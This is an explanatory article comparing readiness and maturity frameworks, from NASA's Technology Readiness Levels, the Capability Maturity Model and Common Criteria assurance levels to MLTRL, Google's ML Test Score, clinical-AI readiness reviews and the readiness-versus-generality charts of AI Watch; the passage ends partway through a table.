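# Readiness and maturity frameworks for machine learning systems: what each one grades

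## What are readiness and maturity scales, and how can they be compared?

Readiness and maturity scales are ordered sets of levels that describe how far something has developed. Engineers use them to decide whether a new component can fly on a spacecraft, and government buyers use them to choose between software contractors. Since about 2017, researchers, public bodies and AI developers have proposed such scales for machine learning. Some grade models as they move towards use. Others grade the organisations that build models, the safeguards around models, or the protection of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up).

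The newer scales are modelled on older ones. A readiness level is a step on a scale that runs from idea to proven use, and the best-known example comes from NASA. A maturity model is a set of ordered levels describing how well developed the practices of an organisation, process or product are, and an influential early one comes from software engineering. The newer scales also draw on assurance levels from computer security, which grade how thoroughly someone has checked a product, and on biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory containment for biological agents.

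### NASA's Technology Readiness Levels

The NASA scale grew out of difficulty moving new technology from research projects into missions. In the 1970s, some NASA projects tried out new concepts while others adapted technology for planned missions. Héder (2017) recounts in *From NASA to EU* that the new concepts too often never reached a mission. When managers compared the successes with the failures, they found that the successful research projects had brought their technology close to flight readiness before handing it over.

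NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, but formal definitions came only in 1989. The levels ran from observing basic principles to validating a system in space. By 1991 NASA was using nine Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs), with the last two covering the finished system and its record in real missions. Mankins's *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995) then gave each level a description, an example and a typical cost.

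A technology needs documents to move up a level. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* reprints a NASA table, then still a draft, that lists the evidence for each level. In these definitions, a "breadboard" is a rough working assembly of parts on a bench.

| TRL | What the technology has reached | Evidence that completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Peer-reviewed publication of the research |
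| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Written description covering feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis or experiments that validate predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Component or breadboard works in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Component or breadboard works in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of scaling requirements |
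| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Prototype works in the operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Actual system complete and qualified | Test results that verify predictions |
| 9 | Actual system proven in a mission | Results from mission operations |

As the levels rise, the object under test becomes more complete and the test more realistic. Mankins gives the example of a new solar-cell material. At TRL 5, engineers build it into an actual solar array, connect it to power supplies and a supporting structure, and test it in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. Simulation isn't enough for a radiator that cools a spacecraft with liquid droplets. It depends on microgravity, vacuum and temperature acting together, so it has to be tested in space even to reach TRL 6.

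A readiness level applies to a technology in a particular setting, and the technology can lose that level if either changes. According to Mankins, a new engine for an existing launch vehicle does not inherit TRL 9 but starts over at whatever level fits. In NASA's example of the space shuttle's fuel cell, a proposed major improvement begins at TRL 1 while the original design stays at TRL 9. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), which draws on interviews with engineers and managers at seven organisations, cites NASA guidance that TRL 9 holds only for an identical unit in an identical configuration and environment. Under the NASA flowchart, the same unit in a different configuration drops to TRL 5.

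### The Capability Maturity Model

In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a way for the US government to assess its software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) sets out the resulting model in full. The model grades the process by which an organisation makes software, not the software itself.

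The scale has five levels. At level 1 (Initial), the process is improvised and success depends on individuals. At level 2 (Repeatable), the organisation tracks cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project. At level 3 (Defined), every project uses a tailored version of one documented, organisation-wide process. At level 4 (Managed), the organisation also measures its work so managers can tell a real change in quality from noise. At level 5 (Optimizing), it uses those measurements to find the causes of defects and keep changing the process.

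The levels above the first consist of eighteen "key process areas" in total. Requirements management belongs to level 2, peer review to level 3 and defect prevention to level 5. An organisation reaches a level only when it meets every goal in every area of that level. A trained team sends out a questionnaire, analyses the answers, visits the site, interviews staff and reads documents, then judges each area. A company may invite such a team in to help it improve, or a government buyer may send one to examine a bidder. Paulk and colleagues concede that repeated appraisals can disagree, partly because a team has to decide what counts as "the organisation" and which projects to sample.

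An organisation's process maturity only loosely predicts whether its products work. Level 1 organisations frequently build working products, though late and over budget. Paulk and colleagues expect higher levels mainly to bring predictability, with delivery dates closer to plan and less scattered. They illustrate this with sketched probability curves and acknowledge that few organisations had reached levels 4 or 5, so in 1993 the top of the scale was based on little experience.

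### Assurance levels in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. Government agencies from twelve countries helped develop it. A document called a security target states the security functions claimed for a product, and evaluators check the product against that document at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

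At EAL1, evaluators test the product against its specification, read the user guidance and search public sources for known weaknesses, all of which they can do without the developer's help. EAL2 adds design information and the developer's own test results. By EAL4, evaluators also examine part of the implementation. This is probably the highest level that a vendor can afford to add to an existing product line. EAL5 requires design descriptions in a semi-formal notation. EAL7 requires formal specifications, and evaluators must independently confirm all the developer's tests instead of a sample. In practice, these requirements limit EAL7 to products with a narrow security function.

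An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) grades how rigorously a product was evaluated, not what the product does. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed maturity model for AI agents, cites the Common Criteria as a precedent for separating a rating from the rigour of the checking behind it. Suppose one vendor claims only that its device encrypts stored files and obtains EAL5, while another claims encryption, access control and tamper detection and obtains EAL3. The first product passed a more rigorous evaluation of fewer claims, so it is not necessarily the safer one to buy. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) gives the same warning.

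A higher level still gives some information about strength, but only for the functions that the security target lists, because from EAL2 upwards evaluators must also show that the product withstands attackers of a given ability. The standard rates that ability as basic at EAL2 and EAL3, enhanced-basic at EAL4, moderate at EAL5 and high at EAL6 and EAL7. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the final draft of a revised edition, keeps all seven levels.

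### What an ordinal scale permits

TRLs, maturity levels and assurance levels are all ordinal scales. Their numbers give only an order. TRL 6 is above TRL 5, but the steps between levels need not be equal. Mankins's cost notes suggest that the steps between TRLs are very unequal. Reaching level 4 costs several times as much as reaching level 3, and reaching level 5 costs several times as much as reaching level 4. Level 8 is typically the most expensive, and level 9 costs less.

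Averaging readiness levels treats every step between them as the same size. If system A has two components, at TRL 3 and TRL 9, and system B has two, at TRL 5 and TRL 6, then A averages 6 and B averages 5.5, so A looks readier.

If we renumber the scale by leaving levels 1 to 3 unchanged and adding three to every level from 4 upwards, the top level becomes 12. The nine levels stay in the same order, which is the only information an ordinal scale contains. But A now averages (3 + 12) / 2 = 7.5 and B averages (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, so B has overtaken A although neither system has changed.

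A comparison on an ordinal scale is safe only if it holds under every renumbering that keeps the levels in order. "B's weakest component is ahead of A's" does hold, with B ahead by 5 to 3 under the old numbers and 8 to 3 under the new. *On characterization of technology readiness level coefficients for design* notes that arithmetic on TRL numbers gives incorrect results, and replaces them with coefficients whose distances are meant to be meaningful, worked out for seven NASA aeronautics technologies. These coefficients can be only as good as the judgements used to produce them.

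Many organisations instead use the minimum rule, which engineers call the weakest-link method and which gives the whole the level of its weakest part. The rule respects the ordering of the levels, but it doesn't show how far away the next level is. A manager at the oil company BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, the assembly that seals an oil well in an emergency. Its new valves were at TRL 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea, so the entire assembly was rated TRL 3, which alarmed senior management. A session in a pressure chamber would have raised the valves to TRL 5 with little effort.

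### Why machine learning strains these scales

Mankins's examples for TRL 9 already include a new artificial intelligence tool in mission control at Johnson Space Center. The TRL scale is a poorer fit for systems that learn from data, because they often break the assumptions behind the evidence in NASA's table.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, defines the operational environment of software in its TRL scale as the platform on which the software runs. That is a reasonable approximation for a conventional program, but a trained model's behaviour also depends on the data it learned from and the data it now receives. Two hospitals may run the same diagnostic model on identical computers, but if their scanners or patients differ, the model is operating in two different environments, and a successful test in one hospital is weak evidence about the other.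 Retraining on changed data produces a different model even if the code stays the same, and on a strict reading of NASA's rule, that model is no longer the identical unit.

Training usually starts from random values and takes examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe can produce models that make different mistakes. A language model also commonly picks its words at random from a set of likely candidates, so it may answer the same question differently twice. Physical components vary too, and engineers have long dealt with that by testing samples. But NASA's table requires agreement with analytical predictions from TRL 4 to TRL 8, and such predictions usually can't be derived from theory for a large learned model. Developers instead measure an error rate on a test set, and its usefulness depends on how well that set represents later use.

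The last difficulty is that evidence of readiness goes out of date. Mankins estimates the cost of reaching TRL 9 as roughly that of a launch plus thirty days of operations, after which the system counts as proven. A fraud detector can work well for its first month and then get worse as criminals change their methods, even if the model stays the same. Developers call such a change in conditions distribution shift or drift. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, describes an assessment as an evaluation at a specific point in time. An assessment of a valve stays useful while the valve and its surroundings stay the same, but a deployed model's surroundings change on their own. Sometimes the model changes too, and Naik and colleagues list silent changes by the company supplying a model among the failures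 peculiar to AI agents. Difficulties like these prompted adaptations such as MLTRL, a ten-level readiness scale for machine learning.

### Five questions for comparing scales

Naik and colleagues compare earlier rating schemes by what they rate, what levels they use, what evidence they accept and who does the assessing. A buyer or regulator also needs to know what happens once the level is assigned. That makes five questions to ask about any scale:

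- What receives the level?
- What property does the level grade?
- What counts as evidence?
- Who assigns the level?
- What follows from it?

The original TRL scale grades a single technology, usually a component, in a stated configuration and environment. It is hard to apply to whole systems. An interviewee at NASA told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether installing a less mature part in a TRL 9 vehicle lowers the vehicle to that part's level, though NASA's written guidance implies that it does.

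The property graded is demonstrated maturity, meaning how complete a version of the technology has worked and under how realistic conditions. According to GAO, a readiness assessment can expose an immature technology, but it does not measure a project's overall risk or its chances of meeting its budget and schedule. A level also does not measure how much work remains before the next one, as in the case of BP's valves.

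Evidence means written results, which from TRL 4 upwards are mostly test results. Reviewers can still disagree about what the definitions require. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviews in which everyone had read the same definition, but one reviewer wanted a specific test and another would accept a simulation.

Mankins's definitions do not specify who should do the rating. Sometimes the technology's lead has to do it because they know the technology best, which can make the rating optimistic. A manager at the machinery maker John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will "interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". GAO distinguishes self-assessments, which help a team manage its work, from formal independent reviews, which inform major decisions.

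The consequences of a level have changed most over the years. In the 1989 scheme, they depended on the kind of component. Electronic circuits could fly at level 5, but propulsion systems needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. Levels also divided up research programmes. Basic programmes covered levels 1 to 4 and focused ones covered 3 to 7, with a deliberate overlap that eased the handover. Héder argues that later users kept the numbers but lost much of this detail. In 1999 GAO recommended that the US Department of Defense accept no technology below TRL 7 in its weapons programmes, and from 2001 the department required TRLs in all new procurement. The European Union then applied the scale across its publicly funded research, from nanotechnology to computing, often without guidance specific to each discipline.

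Some evidence supports requiring a minimum level before a project can proceed. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached TRL 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget, while those with less mature technologies saw development costs grow by 32% on average and ran 20 months late. However, the programmes with mature technologies may simply have been easier. Another study they cite found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and system quality or programme performance. Together, these results suggest that starting with mature technology helps, but that rating it does little unless someone acts on the rating.

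## How do technology readiness levels for machine learning work?

Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) adapt NASA's scale to models that learn from data. Each level sets requirements for the data, the code and the reviewers. Lavin and Renard outlined the scale in a few pages in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020). Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues from universities, software companies and NASA expanded it in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), which also describes projects that had followed it.

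The framework has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. Each ends in a gated review, which a project must pass before it moves on. The team presents its work against its written requirements, and the reviewers either "graduate" the technology or hand back a list of remaining tasks.

| Level | Work | Data | Code | Reviewers | What lets the project pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics, hypotheses | None required | None required | Head of the research team | Clear hypotheses, research plan and data needs |
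| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on specific properties of the method | Sample, real or synthetic | Research standard | Fellow researchers | Rigorous experiments, whether or not the results are good |
| 2. Proof of principle | Trials in simulated settings; a formal requirements document | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Research standard | Research and development team | Reproducible evidence for the earlier research claims |
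| 3. System development | Rebuilding the code so that others can use and extend it | As at Level 2, plus dedicated test sets | Prototype standard | Applied AI staff and engineers join | Sound code, interfaces, documentation and version control |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstration in a real scenario | Real and representative | Prototype standard | Researchers, engineers, subject experts, product managers | Usefulness in at least one application, on several datasets |
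| 5. Capability | Handover from research to product | Real, with pipelines that more people can use | Prototype standard | Research and product staff, other stakeholders | Completed checks on all research requirements; draft product requirements |
| 6. Application development | Engineering for a specific use | Real, plus hostile or altered inputs and new sources | Product standard | Team leads and code reviewers | Product-standard code and legal compliance |
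| 7. Integration | Connecting the model to existing production systems | Real, plus fixed test suites | Product standard | Engineers and quality-assurance staff | Working data pipelines and test suites |
| 8. Flight-ready | Tests of the final form under expected conditions | Live, with automatic logging | Product standard | Every group of stakeholders | Evidence for every requirement; a decision to launch |
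| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and updating | Live, with continuous logging | Product standard | Owners and stakeholders, at regular intervals | No higher level; the review can send parts back |

The code standards rise with the number of people who will depend on the code. Lavin and colleagues discourage full test coverage at Level 1, where experiments are short-lived. Prototype code needs a sound design, documentation and tests, although its programmers expect to replace it. At Level 6, the team writes code for users, with precise specifications and comprehensive tests.

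The data requirement changes most at Level 4. Until then a team can work with simulated data, which helps in medicine, where getting patient records can take months. From Level 4 on, the team needs real data from the intended use, even if its synthetic data reliably matches the real distribution. This requirement fills a gap in the Canadian TRL definitions for software, which count only the computing platform as the operational environment.

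Few projects start at Level 0. A team that adopts an off-the-shelf object recognition model can start at Level 3, according to Lavin and colleagues, or at Level 4, according to the earlier paper by Lavin and Renard. After that, the team may not skip a level.

### A neuropathology tool, from theory to handover

Lavin and colleagues follow one line of research that led to a tool for neuropathology, in this case the microscopic examination of brain tissue for cancer. A model that learns from images represents each image as a point in an abstract space, and the team began with theoretical work on how the curvature of that space affects what the model learns. At Levels 0 and 1, they found that in a hyperbolic space, which has room for many branches, the model arranged unlabelled data by its underlying hierarchy. Reviewers identified image analysis without labels as a promising direction.

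At Level 2, the team generated synthetic data with specific features and checked whether the model's map of the data reflected them. Unusual images stood out on the map, which suggested it could be used for anomaly detection, and the team decided to move on to applied work. Between Levels 3 and 5, the team settled on two applications, slides of brain tissue and defects in metal surfaces. The reviews at these levels added requirements that users be able to interpret the tool's output, that the tool show how uncertain that output was, and that a human expert take part in the analysis.

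The reviews also exposed a possible feedback loop. Pathologists who come to rely on such a tool may give it mainly the slides they find hard, so the incoming data gradually stops resembling the training data. Subject experts helped the team plan tests for this before anyone had built a product.

At each level, the team records what it knows in a TRL Card. The card lists the owners, reviewers and version numbers, along with knowledge that developers often keep in their heads, such as assumptions, data biases and problematic edge cases. The published example is a shortened Level 4 card for "Neuropathology Copilot v1.0". The tool maps the tissue, an expert selects points on the map, and a second model classifies them. The card reports an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer and a running time of about one second per slide, and it lists open, pilot and simulated datasets.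 Under ethics, it states that the data is anonymised and that the team has completed its organisation's checklist.

The most useful entries on the card describe the limits on where that accuracy figure applies. The card lists the assumption that training and production images come from exactly the same sensors, and states that changing the image source means retraining the full model. A hospital with a different scanner can't rely on the 0.97. The card also states that the tool requires a human expert and that nobody has validated it for other diseases. The card seems to be an illustrative example, since it names S. Wozniak as the product owner and S. Jobs as the reviewer.

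At level 5, responsibility moves from researchers to a product team. Lavin and colleagues call the result a "capability", meaning something useful in the world rather than a technique. For example, a method for estimating depth from paired camera images is a technique, while a mobile robot that produces depth images from its own cameras has a capability. The researchers share demonstrations, example scripts or a programming interface so that the knowledge isn't limited to one developer. More engineers will now use and add to the data, so the team also has to decide who is responsible for it.

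By the Level 5 review, the team must have completed the checks that it wrote into its research requirements at Level 2. These cover verification (does the technology meet its specification?) and validation (is it the right thing to build?). The team then drafts a second set of requirements for the product. Lavin and colleagues want this review to be hard to pass because passing it commits the organisation to paying for a product. They contrast this with what they regard as the industry default, in which a team trains a pretrained model further on its own data and deploys it, effectively skipping Levels 5 to 7.

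At Level 6 the neuropathology project split, with product work continuing while researchers looked for better ways to process the data and consulted clinicians. A pharmaceutical company then took over the tool and integrated it into its own software. The published account gives no results from that deployment, so the case is better evidence that MLTRL's documents help with a handover than that its later levels produce a reliable medical product. The team kept the metal-inspection version through Level 9, where differences between sites upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team added this problem to its automated checks.

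### Testing and monitoring from Level 6 to Level 9

At Level 6 the team looks for ways the model can fail before users encounter them. It tests the model on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to provoke mistakes, and on inputs changed in ways that should not affect their meaning. It also brings in data from new sources. The team must decide where the model will run, because a hospital may require all data to stay on its own computers, which makes the model harder to monitor and repair.

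Level 7 connects the model to existing systems. Lavin and colleagues warn that software engineers can't do this safely alone, because faults may lie in assumptions hidden inside the model. They recommend a team that also includes applied AI engineers, and four kinds of test:

- Scenario tests cover critical situations and important subsets of the data.
- A "golden dataset" stays fixed, so the team can compare each version of the model with the last.
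- Metamorphic tests check relations between outputs when nobody knows the correct answer. Rotating a tissue slide, for example, should not change its diagnosis.
- Data tests look for errors at several points in the pipeline, without waiting for the model's accuracy to fall.

These tests address underspecification, in which several models can score equally well during development but behave differently in use. To decide which scenarios matter most, the team multiplies each component's estimated probability of failure by its value, a whole number from 1 to 10. A component with a value of 9 and a 5% chance of failure scores 0.45, and one with a value of 2 and a 20% chance scores 0.40, so the first takes priority. A small change in either probability estimate could reverse the order.

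At Level 8 the team exposes the finished system to real conditions in stages. In shadow testing, the new model receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. In canary testing, it serves a small share of the traffic, which grows if nothing goes wrong. A/B tests compare two versions on different groups of users. Blue/green deployment keeps two production environments, so operators can quickly switch back to the old version. The reviewers then go through every technical and product requirement before deciding whether to launch.

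Level 9 is mainly about monitoring for drift, which can affect the inputs (data drift) or the right answer for a given input (concept drift). The correct answers often arrive late, so the system must record its outputs for later scoring. Problems can also be specific to a location. In a NASA project that uses CCTV cameras to find meteors, fireflies and other insects were misidentified as meteors at stations in Australia and New Zealand. The project can send uncertain sightings to scientists for checking.

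Owners and other stakeholders repeat the Level 9 review for as long as the system runs, at intervals that suit its use. Evidence about a learned model goes out of date, and the scale addresses this mainly through these repeated reviews.

### How a system gets its level and how it loses it

MLTRL grades a whole system at the level of its least mature component. If a classifier has reached Level 7 but the pipeline that feeds it is at Level 4, the system is at Level 4.

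The rule can still overrate a system whose parts work separately but not together. Lavin and colleagues describe a recycling app in which one model recognises an object and the user then responds to its result. A slight decline in the model may go unnoticed because the user's input makes up for it, until an uncommon image causes the app to fail altogether. The lowest component level is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the system's readiness, and the integration tests at Level 7 have to establish whether the parts work together.

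A component can also move down, and MLTRL calls a planned return to an earlier level a switchback. The component must then meet the requirements and pass the reviews of the levels it repeats. In a discovery switchback, the team finds a technical gap, often while joining parts, and sends the component back for more research. In a review switchback, the reviewers order the return, sometimes because money or priorities have changed. An embedded switchback is built into the process, with standard routes from Level 4 to Level 2 and from Level 9 to Level 4.

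Switchbacks need not delay the rest of a project. At Level 8, the meteor team tried a method for learning from its large store of unlabelled footage. The team found the method promising and sent it back to Level 7 for the next version, while the current version went ahead.

The journal version, *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022), adds that a team should not switch back to a level it never completed. A team that started with a ready-made model at Level 4 may lack the skills to return to research at Level 2. If the fault lies in the model itself, a company that built on someone else's model may have no earlier level to return to and will have to replace the model or restrict its use.

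Under MLTRL's strictest rule, any change to a component or module of the deployed version must go back to Level 7 or earlier. NASA's scale treats a changed configuration in much the same way, although MLTRL can send it back fewer levels. The rule suits software released in numbered versions, but it's less clear how it applies to an advertising model that retrains on new data every day. If each retrained model counts as a change, the system will hardly ever be at Level 9 unless the Level 7 and Level 8 tests run automatically.

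### Counting the tests with the ML Test Score

For the Level 7 review, Lavin and colleagues recommend *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 scorecard by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google. It lists 28 tests in four sections of seven, intended mainly for models that train continuously and answer requests on a server. It leaves out ordinary software tests, which a team still needs.

The data tests include automatic checks on inputs, such as whether an adult's height is between one and ten feet. The model tests check whether a simpler model would do as well and whether quality holds up in each important group of users. The infrastructure tests check, among other things, whether the team can quickly restore the previous model. The monitoring tests check for problems after launch, including "training/serving skew", in which the code that prepares training data and the code that prepares live data compute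 the same feature differently.

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point for a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points in each section, and the lowest of the four totals is the final score. The maximum is 7. Suppose the team behind a fraud detector has these results:

| Section | Automated tests | Tests run by hand | Points |
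|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Model | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The detector scores 1.5. Breck and colleagues describe a score above 1 and up to 2 as a first pass at making a system fit for production. The four sections average 3.5, which would fall in the 3-to-5 band they consider appropriate for mission-critical systems. If the team automates the four model tests it now runs by hand, the model section rises to 6 but the final score stays at 1.5. If it instead automates one monitoring test it has never run, the final score rises to 2.5, or "reasonably tested".

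Taking the minimum here requires a stronger assumption than it does for readiness levels, because it compares a count of monitoring tests with a count of data tests as if each test were worth the same. Breck and colleagues deliberately gave the tests equal weight because priorities differ between teams and they wanted every added test to earn credit. They calibrated the bands on Google's own systems. Teams also earn points for running a test, whether or not it passes. Breck and colleagues tell teams to fix whatever fails, but a team could in principle score well while many of its tests are failing.

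Interviews with 36 Google teams suggest that the list of tests is useful even to experienced engineers. No single test was in use at more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered a completely untested thousand-line file that created its model's inputs. Another realised that it had no way of noticing if its worldwide service began to make poor predictions in a single country. Training/serving skew had caused production problems for many teams, yet the test for it was among the least common. Teams that used only images or audio felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them.

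### How ready are published clinical models?

*Machine learning in intensive care medicine*, by Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues, applies readiness levels to the literature on its subject, using a different scale that translates NASA's nine levels into clinical terms. Three intensive-care doctors and a professor of machine learning revised the translation until all four agreed. After trying it on twenty papers, they merged Levels 3 and 4, which both cover model development.

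Fleuren and colleagues scored 172 papers. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) scored 494 studies from 1991 to July 2020 on the same scale. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) continued that search to June 2024 and found another 1,263 studies.

| Clinical level | What the study reports | Fleuren and colleagues | Van de Sande and colleagues | Berkhout and colleagues |
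|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | A problem, a proposal, or a model tested on its original data | 160 | 441 | 936 |
| 5 | Validation on other data, such as another hospital's | 8 | 35 | 302 |
| 6 | A live test whose results staff do not see | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | Use by staff, with checks on safety and workability | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | A trial of the effect on patients | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 9 | Long-term evaluation in routine care | 0 | 0 | 0 |

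Most of the movement has been from Level 4 to Level 5. Level 5 studies made up 14% of the 2020 collection and 34% of the 2024 collection. The share at Level 6 or above fell from 3.6% to 2.0%, although it rose from 1% to 3% a year within the period the 2024 collection covers. Nearly half of the studies in the 2024 collection that developed a model used one family of databases, MIMIC. With such data, researchers can easily publish a new model without connecting it to a hospital's systems.

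The kind of model also differs between levels. A third of the later studies at Level 5 or below predicted deaths, but none of the 25 above Level 5 did. Thirteen of those 25 analysed images or video. Berkhout and colleagues found no language model in clinical workflow, but their search ended in June 2024. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, searched for systematic reviews in December 2025 and found 34, none of which gave evidence of routine, regulated use. Reviews lag behind practice, so this doesn't show what hospitals are doing now.

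These levels describe papers, and a paper can reach a high level on little evidence. One of the ten Level 8 studies in the 2021 review, on controlling blood pressure after heart surgery, had three patients and did not compare their outcomes with those of other patients in any detail. Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models from one level to the next, so their counts can't show what proportion of models eventually advance. The table would also omit a model that a hospital used every day but had published nothing about.

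Reviews in other areas of medicine show a similar pattern. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems for Automating Medical History* used Fleuren's scale to grade systems that question and prioritise patients. It placed 76 of 86 studies at Level 5 or below and six above Level 5, including two at Level 9. All 46 studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* fell between Levels 3 and 5. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) scored 239 studies on an adapted TRL scale and put most systems at early to intermediate stages. Only 14 of those studies had validated a model on outside data.

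### Adoption of MLTRL and the limits of its levels

Medical reviewers have clearly taken up readiness levels, but the intensive-care and triage reviews took theirs from NASA, by way of Fleuren and colleagues, rather than from MLTRL. It is hard to find evidence that organisations unconnected with MLTRL's authors use it, and the cases in the 2021 paper come largely from those authors' own research and employers. Newer scales include the nine-level Unified AI Readiness Level of Vasquez and co-authors (2026).

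The cases also have no comparison group of similar projects run without MLTRL, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the scale and how much from capable teams. Lavin and colleagues call the framework "proven" and argue that without its reviews the meteor team would probably have overlooked some ways of handling imbalanced data. They may well be right about the reviews, which brought in people from other disciplines.

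A team earns an MLTRL level by following a process and showing that its technology meets stated requirements for a stated use. The scale sets no minimum accuracy, and the team and its stakeholders write the requirements. Most reviewers belong to the team's organisation or work with it. Two products at Level 8 may therefore have met very different standards. Lavin and colleagues also suggest using levels as performance targets, which gives a team a reason to rate itself generously.

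The ethics checks have the same limitation. MLTRL includes an ethics checklist in every review, but each organisation writes its own, and no level limits what a model may be built to do. Lavin and Renard's sample card for a solar-panel optimiser covers ethics in three statements: the data contains no biases, the algorithms have a low carbon footprint, and the team has completed its checklist. A recommender that keeps teenagers watching videos late into the night could pass all ten levels, provided that longer viewing was the requirement and the product broke no law. Lavin and colleagues accept that much depends on the people using the scale, which they compare to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot".

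A model can reach a high level even if it can do only a few things. The neuropathology tool could reach Level 9 for brain tissue when used by an expert, and still be untested on every other disease. Some charts show this difference by plotting readiness against generality, the breadth of tasks and conditions a technology is meant to handle.

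## Can one number state how ready an AI system is?

There are two arguments against describing an AI system's readiness with a single number. First, a readiness level means little without a statement of what the system is for. Second, a system can be ready in one respect and unready in another. For example, a fraud detector may run on product-quality code even though its owner has no clear legal right to the data it uses.

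### How the readiness-versus-generality charts work

Robot vacuum cleaners work in many homes and have reached TRL 9. A robot that could also put objects away and clean vertical surfaces while people and pets moved around it would be at a much lower level, so "robotic cleaning" has no single TRL. Researchers working with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, therefore gave each technology several TRLs, one for each level of generality. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) rated twelve technologies this way, and a second edition (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) updated the ratings and covered sixteen technologies.

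Martínez-Plumed and colleagues chart each technology with generality on the horizontal axis and TRL on the vertical axis. No standard scale of generality exists, so they built one for each technology from its history and literature. Each scale is an ordered list of levels that combines how many situations the technology can handle with how much the conditions can vary. For speech recognition, the levels from least to most general are a fixed set of voice commands, large vocabularies in a restricted domain, free speech in restricted contexts with noise and accents, and native-level recognition in any setting.

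Each level is meant to include everything in the level below it. If it does, any system that is ready for the broader level is also ready for the narrower one, so the line on the chart cannot rise. Since this follows from the definitions, the useful information is where the line drops and how far. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues read a steep drop as a sign that the broader version may need fundamental research. They take a flat line at a medium TRL to suggest that the remaining obstacles have more to do with safety, usability or public expectations.

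To place a point on the chart, they used the TRL of the most advanced research team or company at that level of generality. They preferred the best performer to the average because competitors copy digital technology quickly, helped by open publications, open code and staff who change jobs. The rating therefore describes the state of the art and may not apply to a less advanced product that a hospital buys.

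Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made the first ratings themselves, then asked a panel of specialists to estimate the levels from a written rubric and point out relevant research. Where the specialists disagreed with the first ratings, or the evidence or definitions were unclear, the team drew a vertical bar over the plausible range of TRLs. Both editions call the panel independent, but fourteen of the sixteen specialists in the 2020 edition worked at the European Commission or the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as did its three authors. The second edition acknowledges that a wider group and a formal method of reaching consensus would make the ratings more robust.

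### Machine translation as a worked case

For machine translation, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues borrowed categories that already existed in the literature.

| Level | What the machine does | TRL in the 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a human translator | 9 |
| 2 | Translates, while a human edits the text before, during or after | 9 |
| 3 | Translates alone, at low quality | 9 |
| 4 | Translates alone, at high quality, in restricted subject areas | 1 to 3 |
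| 5 | Translates alone, at high quality, in any subject area | 1 |

They cited Google's translation service and DeepL as examples of Level 3, and considered them good enough when a reader needs only the gist of a social media post or a manual. They thought Level 5 was unrealistic in the short or medium term. Their main example was literature, where a translator has to handle metaphor, humour and small differences between synonyms.

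The line drops from TRL 9 to at most TRL 3 between Levels 3 and 4, but those two levels differ in quality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that the first three levels differ mainly in how much the machine does alone, and that generality matters only between Levels 4 and 5. The levels also aren't nested, since a rough translator that accepts any text is not a smaller version of an excellent one that handles only patents. The steepest drop on this chart is therefore poor evidence that generality held translation back.

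Learning by demonstration, in which a system picks up a task from examples of someone doing it, fits the method better. At Level 1, the system learns from thousands of examples in one domain, such as a video game. At Level 2, it needs only a few examples, but its developers have built in knowledge of the domain. This level is rated TRL 9 because of Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, which works out a spreadsheet formula from a few filled-in cells. Level 3 differs only in breadth, in that the same system must learn from a few examples in any domain, and its rating drops to TRL 2.

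### What general-purpose models did to the ratings

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded in 2022 that more general capabilities had not yet reached high TRLs. Four of their charts show the low levels they assigned to the broadest versions.

| Technology | Narrowest level | TRL | Broadest level | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
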